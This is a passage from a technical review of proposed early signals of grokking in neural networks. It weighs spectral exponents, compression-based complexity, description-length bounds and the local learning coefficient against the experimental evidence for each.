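Prakash and Martin also looked for **correlation traps**, which are unusually large eigenvalues that remain after shuffling all the entries of a weight matrix. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the weights' arrangement, so the eigenvalues should follow the Marchenko-Pastur curve. An eigenvalue far above the curve's upper edge must come from the values themselves, such as a few enormous weights or an average far from zero.

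If one weight has size a, the largest eigenvalue is at least a²/N, wherever the shuffle puts that weight. In a 200 × 200 layer whose typical weight has size 1, the upper edge is at 4, so one weight larger than √(4 × 200), or about 28, is enough to create a trap.

Traps reveal little about the onset of grokking. In the follow-up, Prakash and Martin counted none in either network before generalisation or at its peak, and several after test accuracy had fallen. (A table in their first paper listed one trap per MLP layer at the peak, but the paper's text described traps as appearing only later.) Traps may help diagnose the later failure, but their count cannot predict the plateau or the rise because it stays at zero throughout both.

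### Other measures on the same runs

Prakash and Martin compared α with the weight norm and three measures that Golechha had proposed for grokking on real-world tasks:

- **Activation sparsity** is the share of activations below a chosen threshold, averaged over the training examples.
- **Absolute weight entropy** is −Σ|w| ln|w|, summed over the weights in a matrix. Because the formula does not normalise the weights, it depends on their scale, and it falls when weights larger than about 0.37 grow.
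- **Approximate local circuit complexity** measures how much the network's output probabilities change when 10% of the weights are set to zero. It adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, over the training examples.

Without weight decay, the norm rose throughout training, as it had in Golechha's experiment. Activation sparsity also generally increased, with a slight dip or bend near when test accuracy peaked. A similar bend appeared in a control run with a weight decay of 0.01, in which test accuracy stayed near its peak and α settled near 2. Weight entropy and circuit complexity both changed during early learning and grokking.

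Prakash and Martin argue for α on the grounds that it identifies the later collapse, while the other measures do not clearly do so. They accept that the other measures also track the onset of grokking, and they report no lead times that would rank the measures. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer α as an early sign of generalisation. Neither paper includes runs that memorise and never generalise, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

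The number of runs is also unclear. Both papers list a single random seed among the MNIST settings, yet they give averages with error ranges and mention various seeds. The second layer's fall from 2.9 ± 0.7 to 2.3 ± 0.2 is smaller than the ±0.7 error on the starting value, so it would be hard to recognise in a single new run.

### How much depends on the fit

The usual estimate of α from the n eigenvalues above the cut-off is

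α = 1 + n/Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

Suppose the four largest eigenvalues are 1, 2, 4 and 8. With the cut-off at 1, the estimate is 2.0. With the cut-off at 4, only two eigenvalues remain and the estimate is 3.9. By the theory's standards, the same matrix is ideal with the first cut-off but only moderately well trained with the second.

WeightWatcher, the software that Prakash and Martin used, chooses the cut-off that minimises the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. This removes the researcher's discretion, but a small change in the eigenvalues can still move the best cut-off. Small layers also give less precise estimates because they have fewer eigenvalues. Even with the correct cut-off, the standard error of α is roughly (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail, or 0.6 for an α of 4 estimated from 25 eigenvalues. The MLP's hidden layers have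 only 200 eigenvalues each and the transformer's embedding has at most 114, and the fit uses only those in the tail.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, measured α in 10,000 untrained 512 × 512 layers. The values averaged 11 and ranged from 3.5 to 57. About 17% fell between 2 and 6, the range that supposedly indicates a well-trained layer. They also trained 100 MLPs on MNIST and pooled the eigenvalues of each layer. In every layer, a log-normal distribution, a truncated power law and a stretched exponential all fitted the tail significantly better than a plain power law. In larger pre-trained models, most of these comparisons were inconclusive.

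A low value can be misleading too. *SETOL* (2025), which develops the theory behind the ideal value of 2, warns that correlation traps and rank collapse can make α smaller than expected. Prakash and Martin found it very hard to fit the tail reliably in their transformer, because the entire spectrum resembled a power law with an exponent far below 2. This weakens the transformer result, even though its average α was very close to the predicted value.

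### Different weights, same function

Mason-Williams and colleagues also object to judging a network from its weights alone. They start with a two-layer network f(x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Doubling W₁ doubles every hidden activation, because ReLU(2z) = 2ReLU(z). Halving W₂ then restores the original output for every input.

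In a network with a single hidden unit, an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4 turn an input of 1 into 12. Weights of 6 and 2 do the same, but the weight norm rises from 5 to 6.3. Multiplying the incoming weight by a larger factor and dividing the outgoing weight by the same factor can make the norm arbitrarily large without changing any output. Averaging the norms of the two layers does not prevent this.

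This rescaling multiplies every eigenvalue of a layer by the same factor, so it does not change α, effective rank or stable rank, which depend only on the ratios between eigenvalues. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) had already separated measures of scale, such as norms, from measures of shape, such as α. The rescaling argument on its own counts only against measures of scale.

To change α as well, Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced one layer of a trained network at a time, either with its own values from before training or with fresh random ones. Their MLPs had five hidden layers and an average test accuracy of 96.8%. Restoring the third, fourth or fifth layer to its initial values lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points but scattered α widely, mostly above 6. Fresh random values gave a similar spread of α but reduced accuracy almost to guessing. The exponent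 therefore could not distinguish replacements that preserved accuracy from those that destroyed it. Neither could stable rank or a normalised spectral entropy closely related to effective rank.

Unlike the doubling and halving, these replacements preserve the function only approximately. Networks with the third layer restored gave the same prediction as the original on about 96% of test images. But an exact transformation can also change the shape of the spectrum. If one doubles the incoming weights of a single hidden unit and halves its outgoing weights, the function stays the same while the ratios between singular values generally change. For a first layer equal to the 2 × 2 identity matrix, the singular values go from 1 and 1 to 2 and 1, and the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.89. (The local learning coefficient is designed to be insensitive to such changes of coordinates.)

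Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks with the singular values of every layer fixed, so that only the directions could change. Networks with α held at 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20 reached similar test accuracies on MNIST, about 90% in the 18–20 range. In a separate experiment with every singular value fixed at 1, accuracy reached 95.5%, compared with 97.5% when the singular values could also change. A network can therefore generalise without any change in its spectrum, although freezing the spectrum somewhat reduces accuracy. A better α also doesn't guarantee better performance. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help* (2026) replaced LayerNorm with a function that bounds the activations. In one model, this raised the share of layers with α below 6 from 63.6% to 92.2% but increased validation loss by 27.9%.

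None of these experiments involved grokking. They rule out α as a general test of whether a network generalises, but it could still be informative within a single training recipe, as the weight norm is. A high α is also arguably a correct description of a layer restored to its initial values, since that layer is untrained and the network may work because its other layers compensate. But test accuracy depends on what the whole network computes, which α does not describe.

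Mason-Williams and colleagues presented an early version of their objection, *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* (2025), at the same workshop as Prakash and Martin's first paper. The closest thing to a published reply is Prakash and Martin's follow-up, which came out before the full objection. They do not address the early version directly, but they call α a secondary signal and concede that a value near 2 does not guarantee good performance. They also note that some very well-trained networks have layers with α far above 2, which the theory does not yet explain.

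## Does a network become more compressible as it generalises?

A network that has memorised its training pairs has to store thousands of separate answers, while one that has learned modular addition needs only a rule. If the rule takes less space, then once the network generalises, a saved copy of it should compress to a smaller file. Effective rank and α each measure one kind of simplicity in one matrix at a time, whereas compression can exploit many kinds of pattern anywhere in the network.

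The **description length** of data D under a model M is C(M) + H(D | M). The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second is the number needed to correct its mistakes. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one with the smallest total.

For addition modulo 113, training on 20% of the 12,769 pairs gives 2,554 examples. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits to store, so a lookup table of the answers takes about 17,400 bits, or 2.2 kilobytes. The table needs no corrections, but it is as long as the list of answers, so it saves nothing. A program that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder might take 50 bytes. It needs no corrections either, and it gives the right answer for the other 10,215 pairs too.

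The **Kolmogorov complexity** K(s) of a string s is the length of the shortest program that prints s. A string of a million ones has a very short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. No algorithm can compute K in general, but any compressed file gives an upper bound, because the file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the original. A small compressed file therefore proves that a network is simple, but a large one doesn't prove that it is complex, because the compressor may have missed a pattern.

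### Why zipping the weights shows so little

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) compressed the raw weights of transformers with bzip2, a standard compression program. The size of the compressed files hardly changed during training, apart from a slight dip around step 1,000, when the regularised networks generalised.

Most of the file of saved weights is noise. The weights start as random numbers, and training adds more randomness. A computer usually stores each weight in 32 bits, 23 of which hold its digits, and the later digits have little pattern for a compressor to exploit. Halving a weight changes only its exponent and leaves those digits the same, so even a large fall in the weight norm barely shrinks the compressed file.

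In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found the same with another program, gzip, when the compressed size of the raw weights did not track learning in MLPs trained on images of clothing. They also rounded each weight in five large image classifiers to 16 bits and examined each bit position separately. Nearly all the structure was in the first five positions, and the last ones were close to random.

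### Discarding what the loss does not need

DeMoss and colleagues therefore used lossy compression, which discards detail before compressing. JPEG discards image detail that people hardly notice. Here the training loss L determines what can go. A simplified set of weights θ̂ is an acceptable replacement for the original weights θ if

|L(θ, D) − L(θ̂, D)| < ε,

where D is the training data. The left-hand side is the distortion, and ε is the largest distortion allowed. For each saved network, the procedure has five steps:

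1. **Truncate each matrix to low rank.** Divide the singular values by their sum and keep the largest ones until their shares add up to at least τ. With singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 and τ = 0.7, two directions remain. An m × n matrix cut to rank k takes k(m + n) numbers instead of mn, so a 128 × 512 matrix gets smaller only if k is at most 102. Above that, the procedure keeps the original matrix.
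2. **Round the remaining numbers** to multiples of Δ, using Q(θ, Δ) = round(θ/Δ) × Δ. With Δ = 0.1, both 0.337 and 0.289 become 0.3. The coarser the rounding, the more often values repeat.
3. **Check the distortion** and reject the result if it is ε or more.
4. **Compress** an accepted result with bzip2 and record the file size.
5. **Repeat with new values of τ and Δ**, which a search algorithm chooses on the basis of the earlier trials, and report the smallest file.

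The main experiments used ε = 1, which is a generous allowance. A network that has fitted its training data has a loss near 0, and guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113, or 4.7. At a loss of 1, the network typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 37%, so the compressed copy can be much less certain than the original. However, complexity followed the same course when DeMoss and colleagues varied ε.

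This criterion also explains why an untrained network can count as simple even though its weights are random. Its loss is close to that of guessing, and a network with all-zero weights does equally well, so the procedure can discard nearly everything. The measure therefore depends on what the network has learned. It requires training labels but no held-out data.

### Four operations modulo 113

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six seeds for each operation. For addition and multiplication, they used one-layer networks and trained on 20% of the pairs. For subtraction and division, they used two layers and 30% of the pairs. With regularisation, complexity rose while the networks memorised, peaked at about the time they had fitted the training data, and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, the networks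 generally stayed at high complexity and never generalised. The unregularised network collapsed during memorisation on subtraction and division, so addition and multiplication give the clearer comparison.

The result depends on a good compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues skipped the low-rank step and only rounded the weights, the files were about twice as large. Compressed size still rose and fell in networks trained with the researchers' own regulariser, but not in those trained on addition and subtraction with weight decay alone. Those networks had also grokked, so a flat curve from a weak compressor does not mean that a network has failed to generalise.

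The file size is also not independent of the rank measures, because the compression includes a low-rank step. The effective rank of the regularised networks fell as they generalised, and truncation loses less information when the effective rank is lower. Some of the fall in file size therefore reflects the fall in rank.

### How small would the file have to be?

Description length can do more than accompany generalisation, because a short enough description guarantees it. The guarantee DeMoss and colleagues use comes from Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

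test error ≤ training error + √[(K + 2 ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the complexity of the network and n is the number of training examples. There are few short programs, so it is unlikely that one of them fits many random examples by luck.

With 2,554 examples, 2n is 5,108. The square root stays below 1, or 100% error, only if K is at most about 5,100. DeMoss and colleagues give no unit for K in this formula, but Lotfi and colleagues multiply the number of bits by ln 2, which makes the limit about 7,300 bits, or 0.9 kB. Their version gives the following bounds for a model with no training errors, at 95% confidence:

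| Description | Size | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|
| Short program for the rule | 50 bytes | 24% |
| Largest description with a bound below 100% | 0.9 kB | 100% |
| Lookup table of the training answers | 2.2 kB | 154% |
| Compressed network of this size | 25 kB | 521% |

The one-layer transformer has roughly 226,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes, and takes up about 900 kB uncompressed. To meet the limit, the compressed file could use only one bit for every 31 weights. DeMoss and colleagues report compression 30 to 40 times better than naive approaches, which would leave a file of about 20–30 kB. All their bounds were vacuous, meaning no better than guessing, although their own regulariser gave the lowest one.

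If that estimate is right, the compressed networks were also about ten times longer than the lookup table. The table would then be the better model by the minimum description length principle, even though it cannot generalise to new inputs. The fall in file size shows that the networks became simpler, but not that they became simple enough for simplicity to explain why they generalised.

Lotfi and colleagues obtained useful bounds for language models with hundreds of millions of weights. They had far more data, and they made the models compressible from the start by letting training change the weights only within a small set of directions. The description then covers only that change and does not need to include the random initial weights. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) bounds the test error of a two-layer network on modular addition using its margin instead of description length. The margin is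 how far the correct answer's score leads the next highest, relative to the size of the weights.

### When the complexity falls

DeMoss and colleagues judged the timing from plotted curves and reported no lead times. Generalisation came while complexity was falling from its peak, so the measure is coincident on the available evidence. The fall may have begun before test accuracy rose above chance, but checking this would require an alarm rule and a comparison with the 10% mark. Generalisation also came at around step 1,000, which left little time for a long lead.

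Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found a later fall with a different estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. They rounded each weight to eight binary digits, divided the digits at each position into 4 × 4 blocks, and looked up each block's complexity in a table. The table comes from simulating many small programs, and a block counts as simpler if more of those programs print it. In a two-layer MLP trained on half of the possible additions modulo 97, with three seeds, complexity stayed high while the validation loss was high. It started to fall only after that loss had reached zero, and then kept falling.

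The two results need not conflict. DeMoss and colleagues' method can discard a useless component as soon as the loss no longer depends on it. The block method does not use the loss, so it still counts the component until training has removed it from the weights. But the architectures and training fractions also differed, and nobody has yet applied both methods to the same run.

In a third experiment, reported in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied a block method to a 48-layer transformer learning arithmetic modulo 97. They sorted each layer's weights into four equally large groups by value, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor could not affect the result. Complexity dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the network began to generalise. But their analysis centres on four checkpoints, at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and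 100,000, which are too far apart to show whether complexity fell before or after generalisation began. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also warn that older block methods lose sensitivity in large networks, because almost every possible block appears and the estimate mostly reflects repeats.

The false-alarm rate is unknown for all three methods. The unregularised networks of DeMoss and colleagues are negative controls, but they have the same weakness as other controls that change the weight decay. Training a network on shuffled labels with the regulariser still on would show whether the compressed file shrinks after memorisation even when the network cannot generalise.

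### Does compression cause the jump?

DeMoss and colleagues conclude that a transition in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. They begin by noting that a single positive weight no larger than λ, stored with precision δ, can hold log₂(λ/δ) bits. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 6.6 bits, and halving λ or doubling δ reduces this by one bit. Weight decay limits λ, but a small weight can still carry information in its fine digits. DeMoss and colleagues therefore regard the weight norm as an incomplete measure of complexity.

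Their regulariser combines three ingredients:

- **Noise** limits the precision. At every step, the network computes its answers with weights θ + δz, where z is fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Detail much finer than δ then becomes useless. They set δ to 0.01 for addition and multiplication and to 0.001 for the other two operations.
- **A spectral-entropy penalty** adds βH to the loss, where H is the entropy in the definition of effective rank and β is 0.1. The penalty therefore pushes the rank down directly.
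- **Weight decay** of 1.0 limits the range.

Networks trained with weight decay, noise and an entropy penalty grokked, and they compressed to smaller files than networks trained with weight decay alone. The smaller size is partly by design, because the compression procedure rounds weights and truncates matrices, and the noise makes the rounding easier while the entropy penalty makes the truncation easier. The unregularised networks lacked all three ingredients, so comparing against them cannot isolate compression as the cause of generalisation. Networks trained with weight decay alone also grokked, so the noise and the entropy penalty are not necessary for grokking.

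Forcing a network to be simpler does not reliably help either, since the rank caps that Mehendale and Chopra imposed did not speed up grokking. A direct test of the causal claim would vary compressibility during the plateau while matching weight norm and logit size.

There is also a gap between describing a network's weights and describing the function it computes, as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, in *Grokking as Simplification*, also attribute grokking to compression but measure the function instead, with a quantity called the linear mapping number. (*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects the compressibility of weights to the local learning coefficient.)

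### Grokking without a neural network

If falling complexity explains grokking, the same delay should appear in other models that trade accuracy against complexity. Miller, O'Neill and Bui tested this in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023). They proposed that training first finds a complex solution with low error, because such solutions are easier to reach, and that a complexity penalty then slowly moves the model to a simpler one.

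The simplest case was a linear model trained to classify whether a number x was positive. It received x and three distracting features, x², x³ and sin(100x), and started with almost all its weight on those three. It fitted its two training points early and improved on new points much later. Without a penalty on large weights, it did not grok even after a million epochs. The result supports the proposed mechanism, but the starting weights were chosen to produce grokking.

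They also used Gaussian processes, which predict a value from nearby training examples and have adjustable settings for how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. These models grokked on two classification tasks, and removing the complexity term from training again eliminated the grokking. But the measured complexity showed no clear relation to when grokking occurred. The measure compared the fitted model with a reference model, the prior, whose settings also changed during training. A model identical to its prior would therefore score zero, however complicated both were.

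A Bayesian neural network gave a cleaner measurement. It stores a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and its description length is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained distribution Q and a prior P fixed in advance. If both are normal distributions with fixed widths, only the squared weights affect this length, so the squared weight norm is itself a description length under one particular code. On a parity task with 27 irrelevant inputs, error fell before complexity. The network grokked while complexity was falling fastest, so the two coincided, as they did in the transformers. The network also spent longer at low error and high complexity when its starting point led to a longer delay.

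*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) attributes a similar effect entirely to the gradual learning of useful features. It trained Recursive Feature Machines, which alternate between fitting a model based on similarities between examples and re-weighting the input features that matter most. They grokked modular arithmetic without a neural network or gradient descent. The learned features formed circulant blocks, in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above, so a 97 × 97 block has 9,409 entries but only 97 independent numbers. Learning the right features therefore also makes the model more compressible, and the experiment does not separate feature learning from compression as explanations. A circulant block can have full rank, so a measure of rank alone could miss this compressibility.

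### Measuring complexity from the course of learning

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure a network's complexity without compressing its weights. They divide the training data into blocks, train a network on the first, and use it to predict the labels in the second. They then add the second block to the training data, predict the third, and so on. Each label takes −log₂ p bits to encode, where p is the probability the network gave it, so a label predicted with 90% confidence takes 0.15 bits and a guess among ten classes takes 3.3. The total is the **prequential code length**. They subtract the code length of the same labels under the final network to get the regret, which is their measure of the model's complexity.

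Under certain conditions, the expected regret is provably at least the description length of the trained weights, and this result gives a bound on test error. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and above 0.9 across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100. This is strong evidence that some form of description length tracks generalisation. However, the regret is calculated from each network's predictions on a block of data that it hasn't yet been trained on, so it should be related to test error anyway.

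Yang and colleagues therefore answer the question in the title with a conditional yes, but the conditions exclude much of what makes grokking unusual. The proof requires that the weights leave real uncertainty about which training labels produced them. They note that this fails under strong memorisation, when the weights almost identify the labels, and a network on the plateau may be in that state. They did not test any networks that grok. Modular addition would also pose a practical problem, because the networks trained on the early blocks would have too little data to generalise. Those networks' wrong predictions would make the regret large even if the final network had learned the rule.

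## Does the local learning coefficient fall when a network generalises?

The length of a network's description depends partly on how precisely each weight must be stated. A rough value is enough if the loss stays low when the weight changes a little. The **local learning coefficient** (LLC) uses the loss to measure how much precision the weights need, without a compression program. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same function. A network that has memorised its training pairs presumably needs more precise weights than one that has learned a rule, so its LLC should fall when it groks.

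### Room around a solution

Suppose a network has one weight w, and its loss is w². The loss is lowest at w = 0, and it stays within ε of that minimum for weights between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, a factor of 10, and the second from 0.63 to 0.2, a factor of about 3.2. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent of ε, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A lower LLC means that the interval shrinks more slowly as ε decreases.

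With more weights, the length becomes a volume. For small ε, the volume of weights near a minimum w* whose loss is within ε of the minimum is

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number, called the multiplicity, that has a much weaker effect than λ. If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, λ is d/2. For two weights with the loss w₁² + w₂², λ is therefore 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ can take any value and λ is 1/2. Doubling λ gives an effective number of weights, in which a direction counts for less if the loss rises as slowly as w⁴.

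Unlike the weight norm, the LLC does not change when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the function unchanged. For example, substituting u = 2w turns the loss w² into u²/4 and doubles the length of the interval of good values to 4ε^(1/2), which doubles the constant c but leaves the exponent at 1/2. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) prove that the LLC is also unchanged by a broad class of other smooth changes of coordinates.

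### Sample size and training time

Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every setting of the weights according to how well it fits the data. A region with more good settings therefore has a higher total probability. The negative logarithm of that total, leaving out a normalising constant, is the region's free energy. With n training examples, the free energy of the region around w* is approximately

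F ≈ nL(w*) + λ ln n,

where L is the average training loss. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. If two solutions fit the data equally well and their LLCs differ by 10, the simpler one is favoured by a factor of roughly n^10, which is 10^30 for 1,000 examples. The preference grows with n because more data make small errors more costly. Only weights very close to each minimum remain plausible, and the LLC determines how many of those there are.

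*Compressibility Measures Complexity* describes a trade-off between fit and complexity, in which more data can also favour the more complex solution if it fits better. Suppose the simpler solution has an LLC lower by 5 but a loss higher by 0.01. Its free energy is lower up to about 4,170 examples, after which 0.01n exceeds 5 ln n. A lower LLC therefore settles which solution is favoured only when both fit about equally well. This is roughly true on the plateau, where memorising and generalising solutions can both bring the training loss close to zero.

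However, n is the number of training examples, which stays fixed during a grokking run. The formula doesn't include the number of training steps, so it cannot predict when a network will switch from one solution to another. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the LLC to rank solutions and attribute the timing of the switch to the optimiser. To connect the ranking to training, they use an approximation in which noisy training updates behave like random samples from a Bayesian distribution. A network would then tend to drift towards solutions surrounded by a larger volume of low-loss parameters. They acknowledge that there is not yet a full theoretical link between this distribution and actual training.

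### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a network with thousands of weights. Most studies use an estimator that Lau and colleagues proposed in 2023. It starts from the saved weights w* and takes a series of small steps. Each step moves the weights down the gradient of the training loss, adds random noise and pulls them back towards w*, as if on an elastic tether. After discarding the first steps, one averages the loss along the path and computes

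λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the path − loss at w*).

Here β is the inverse temperature, which sets the strength of the loss relative to the noise. If the weights can move far from w* in many directions without raising the loss much, the estimate is low. In the one-weight examples, a long path without a tether has an average loss of 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4.

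In a real network, the estimate depends heavily on the settings. Steps that are too large make the path unstable, while steps that are too small barely move the weights and give an estimate close to zero. With a low nβ, the path may move into the region around another solution. A higher nβ keeps the path local but makes the estimate noisier. A short path may not explore the region properly. Cullen and colleagues varied only the tether strength and the step size for a single trained network, and their estimates differed by orders of magnitude.

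A quadratic loss shows why the tether matters so much. If the loss has second derivative h in some direction, and the tether adds (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² to the quantity that the path tends to keep low, that direction contributes nβh / (2(nβh + γ)) to the estimate instead of 1/2. Cullen and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 5 in their main experiments. With these settings, a direction with h = 1 contributes 0.43 and one with h = 0.01 contributes only 0.03, although by definition they should contribute equally.

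*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) checked the estimator on models with known local learning coefficients (LLCs). One was a linear network with 100 inputs, r hidden units and 100 outputs, whose theoretical LLC is 100r − 0.5r². The estimates were somewhat low but followed a curve of the right shape, with terms 87.3r − 0.43r².

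The estimates were also too low for polynomials of degree up to 1,000, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval around zero. A likely reason is that high powers of small numbers are almost zero (0.5²⁰ is about one millionth), so the corresponding coefficients hardly affect the loss and a tethered path misses them. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials become the same function on a restricted interval, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval.

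The theoretically recommended value of β is 1/ln n, but *Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports that it did not give stable estimates for the language models it tested. With other settings, the estimates were only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. The paper therefore compares checkpoints of the same model measured with the same settings, and assumes that any distortion is similar throughout training. The grokking studies rely on the same assumption.

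### Checkpoints on a slope

The LLC is defined at a minimum, but a network in the middle of training is often on a slope. The path can then reach a lower loss than at its starting point, which makes the estimate negative. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the estimate for a linear loss with gradient g. In the notation above, it is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, so it reflects the steepness of the slope and the strength of the tether rather than the complexity of a solution.

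Cai also trained five MLPs on MNIST and measured them with three reference losses. The usual choice is the loss at the checkpoint. The alternatives are the lowest loss along the path and the lowest loss along the path from the final checkpoint.

| Reference loss | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the checkpoint | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Lowest along the path | 235 | 117 | 91 |
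| Lowest along the final path | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |

All three rows use the same paths, but the first estimate rises during training and the other two fall. In a grokking run, the problem should be worst during memorisation, when the training loss is still dropping quickly. It is smaller on the plateau, although weight decay keeps the network slightly away from the minimum of the training loss.

In 2019, Imai proposed another method, which does not use the reference loss. It multiplies the variance of the loss along the path by (nβ)², which also gives 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Researchers often compute each loss on a small random batch of data, and the differences between batches add to the variance. In one of Cai's artificial examples, with a target of about 0.55, this noise raised the estimate to 6.8. Cai's correction evaluates several batches at every point on the path, measures how much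 their losses differ and subtracts the effect, which brought the estimate down to 0.58.

On MNIST, the correction reversed the apparent trend. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected value fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected value rose from 180 to 228. Both changes occurred in all five networks. The corrected value therefore rose as test loss improved from 0.094 to 0.075. The average rise ranged from 5.5 to 101 across four tether widths. Cai's networks did not grok, and nobody has yet reported applying this correction to a grokking run.

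### The curve in networks that grok

In 2023, Panickssery and Vaintrob ran a hackathon project called *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. According to Cullen and colleagues, they found that the LLC, computed only from training data, changed in a similar way to the validation loss. Cullen and colleagues repeated the measurement with 100 random seeds. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on 40% of the addition table modulo 53. Each unit squares its input, which makes the network easier to analyse. The weight decay was 0.00001, far weaker than in most of the experiments described earlier.

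The average LLC rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy stayed high and validation accuracy climbed. The same general pattern appeared with other moduli, widths, learning rates and weight decays. According to Cullen and colleagues, the peak came before the transition to generalisation. If that means before validation accuracy reached 10%, the peak is anticipatory. But they judged the order from plotted curves and give neither a lead time nor a threshold for the transition.

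Averaging over seeds adds to the uncertainty, because if the networks grok at different times, a peak that comes first in the average curves may not come first in every run. A peak can also be recognised only after the LLC has fallen for a while, so any warning would come later than the peak. Comparing the LLC with accuracy may also make it look more useful than it is. Validation loss can start falling before accuracy changes, because the correct answer's score can rise for some time before it becomes the highest. The LLC's clearest advantage over validation loss is that it needs no held-out examples.

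In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tracked the LLC and a count of the features in a network's activations. They trained a small MLP on addition modulo 53, with one seed, and saved it 100 times over 25,000 steps. To count features, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as combinations of a few entries from a larger dictionary. They then applied the effective-rank formula to each entry's share of the total activation.

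In Bereska and colleagues' run, the LLC rose early and then declined smoothly, with no sharp drop when the network generalised. The feature count did drop sharply at that point, so it is a coincident measure in this run. The two measures had a correlation of 0.908 across checkpoints, but any two quantities that decline over the same run will correlate strongly. The study used nβ = 2, compared with 30 in the 100-seed experiment, so the LLC values from the two are not comparable.

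Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after grokking only in those. The other 332 could have served as negative controls to check for false alarms. Neither of the other two studies compares its curves with runs that never generalise, so it is unknown whether the LLC also peaks and falls in a network that only memorises.

Lakkapragada used the 168 runs to test whether the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The slope had the predicted sign, but the fit was weak. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states. Lakkapragada measured the difference in free energy between the states instead, and left estimating the barrier to future work. This difference could not be used to forecast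 grokking, because calculating it requires a value from the network after it has grokked.

The LLC also cannot rank networks with different architectures by how well they generalise. In a side experiment on fitting sine waves, Lakkapragada found that a wide MLP that had memorised the data had a lower LLC than a simple linear model that generalised. The wide network had so many redundant weights that its memorised solution left more room for the weights to change without raising the loss.

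Cullen and colleagues come closest to an intervention by varying the learning rate. Higher rates gave a lower peak LLC and less severe grokking, which they measured as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the run. They describe the link to the LLC as an interpretation. The learning rate affects training throughout, so it could change the peak LLC and the severity of grokking separately.

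### The Hessian trace peaks too

Curvature is a simpler measure of the room around a solution. The **Hessian trace** is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. It is 2 for the loss w² and 200 for 100w², although the LLC is 1/2 for both. For w⁴, the trace at the minimum is zero, while the LLC is 1/4. The trace therefore depends on the scale of the weights and misses any room that the second derivative does not capture. However, it is easier to estimate, because the calculation needs no tether or temperature. The trace equals the average of vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives and v is a vector whose entries are randomly 1 or −1.

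Cullen and colleagues estimated the trace with 100 random vectors at each checkpoint of their 100-seed experiment. It followed the LLC closely until the end of grokking, and both peaked before the transition. After training and validation accuracy levelled off, the LLC kept falling but the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while the directions still in use became steeper.

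The earlier agreement may come partly from the estimator. In the formula for a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h well below γ/nβ, or about 0.17 with their settings, contributes roughly nβh/2γ. If most directions are that shallow, the sum is roughly proportional to the Hessian trace. A steep direction contributes at most 1/2, so the LLC and the trace diverge when a few directions become very steep while many others flatten, which would fit the later divergence. Any early sign of grokking visible in the LLC was also visible in the trace.

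### Do the formulas predict a fall?

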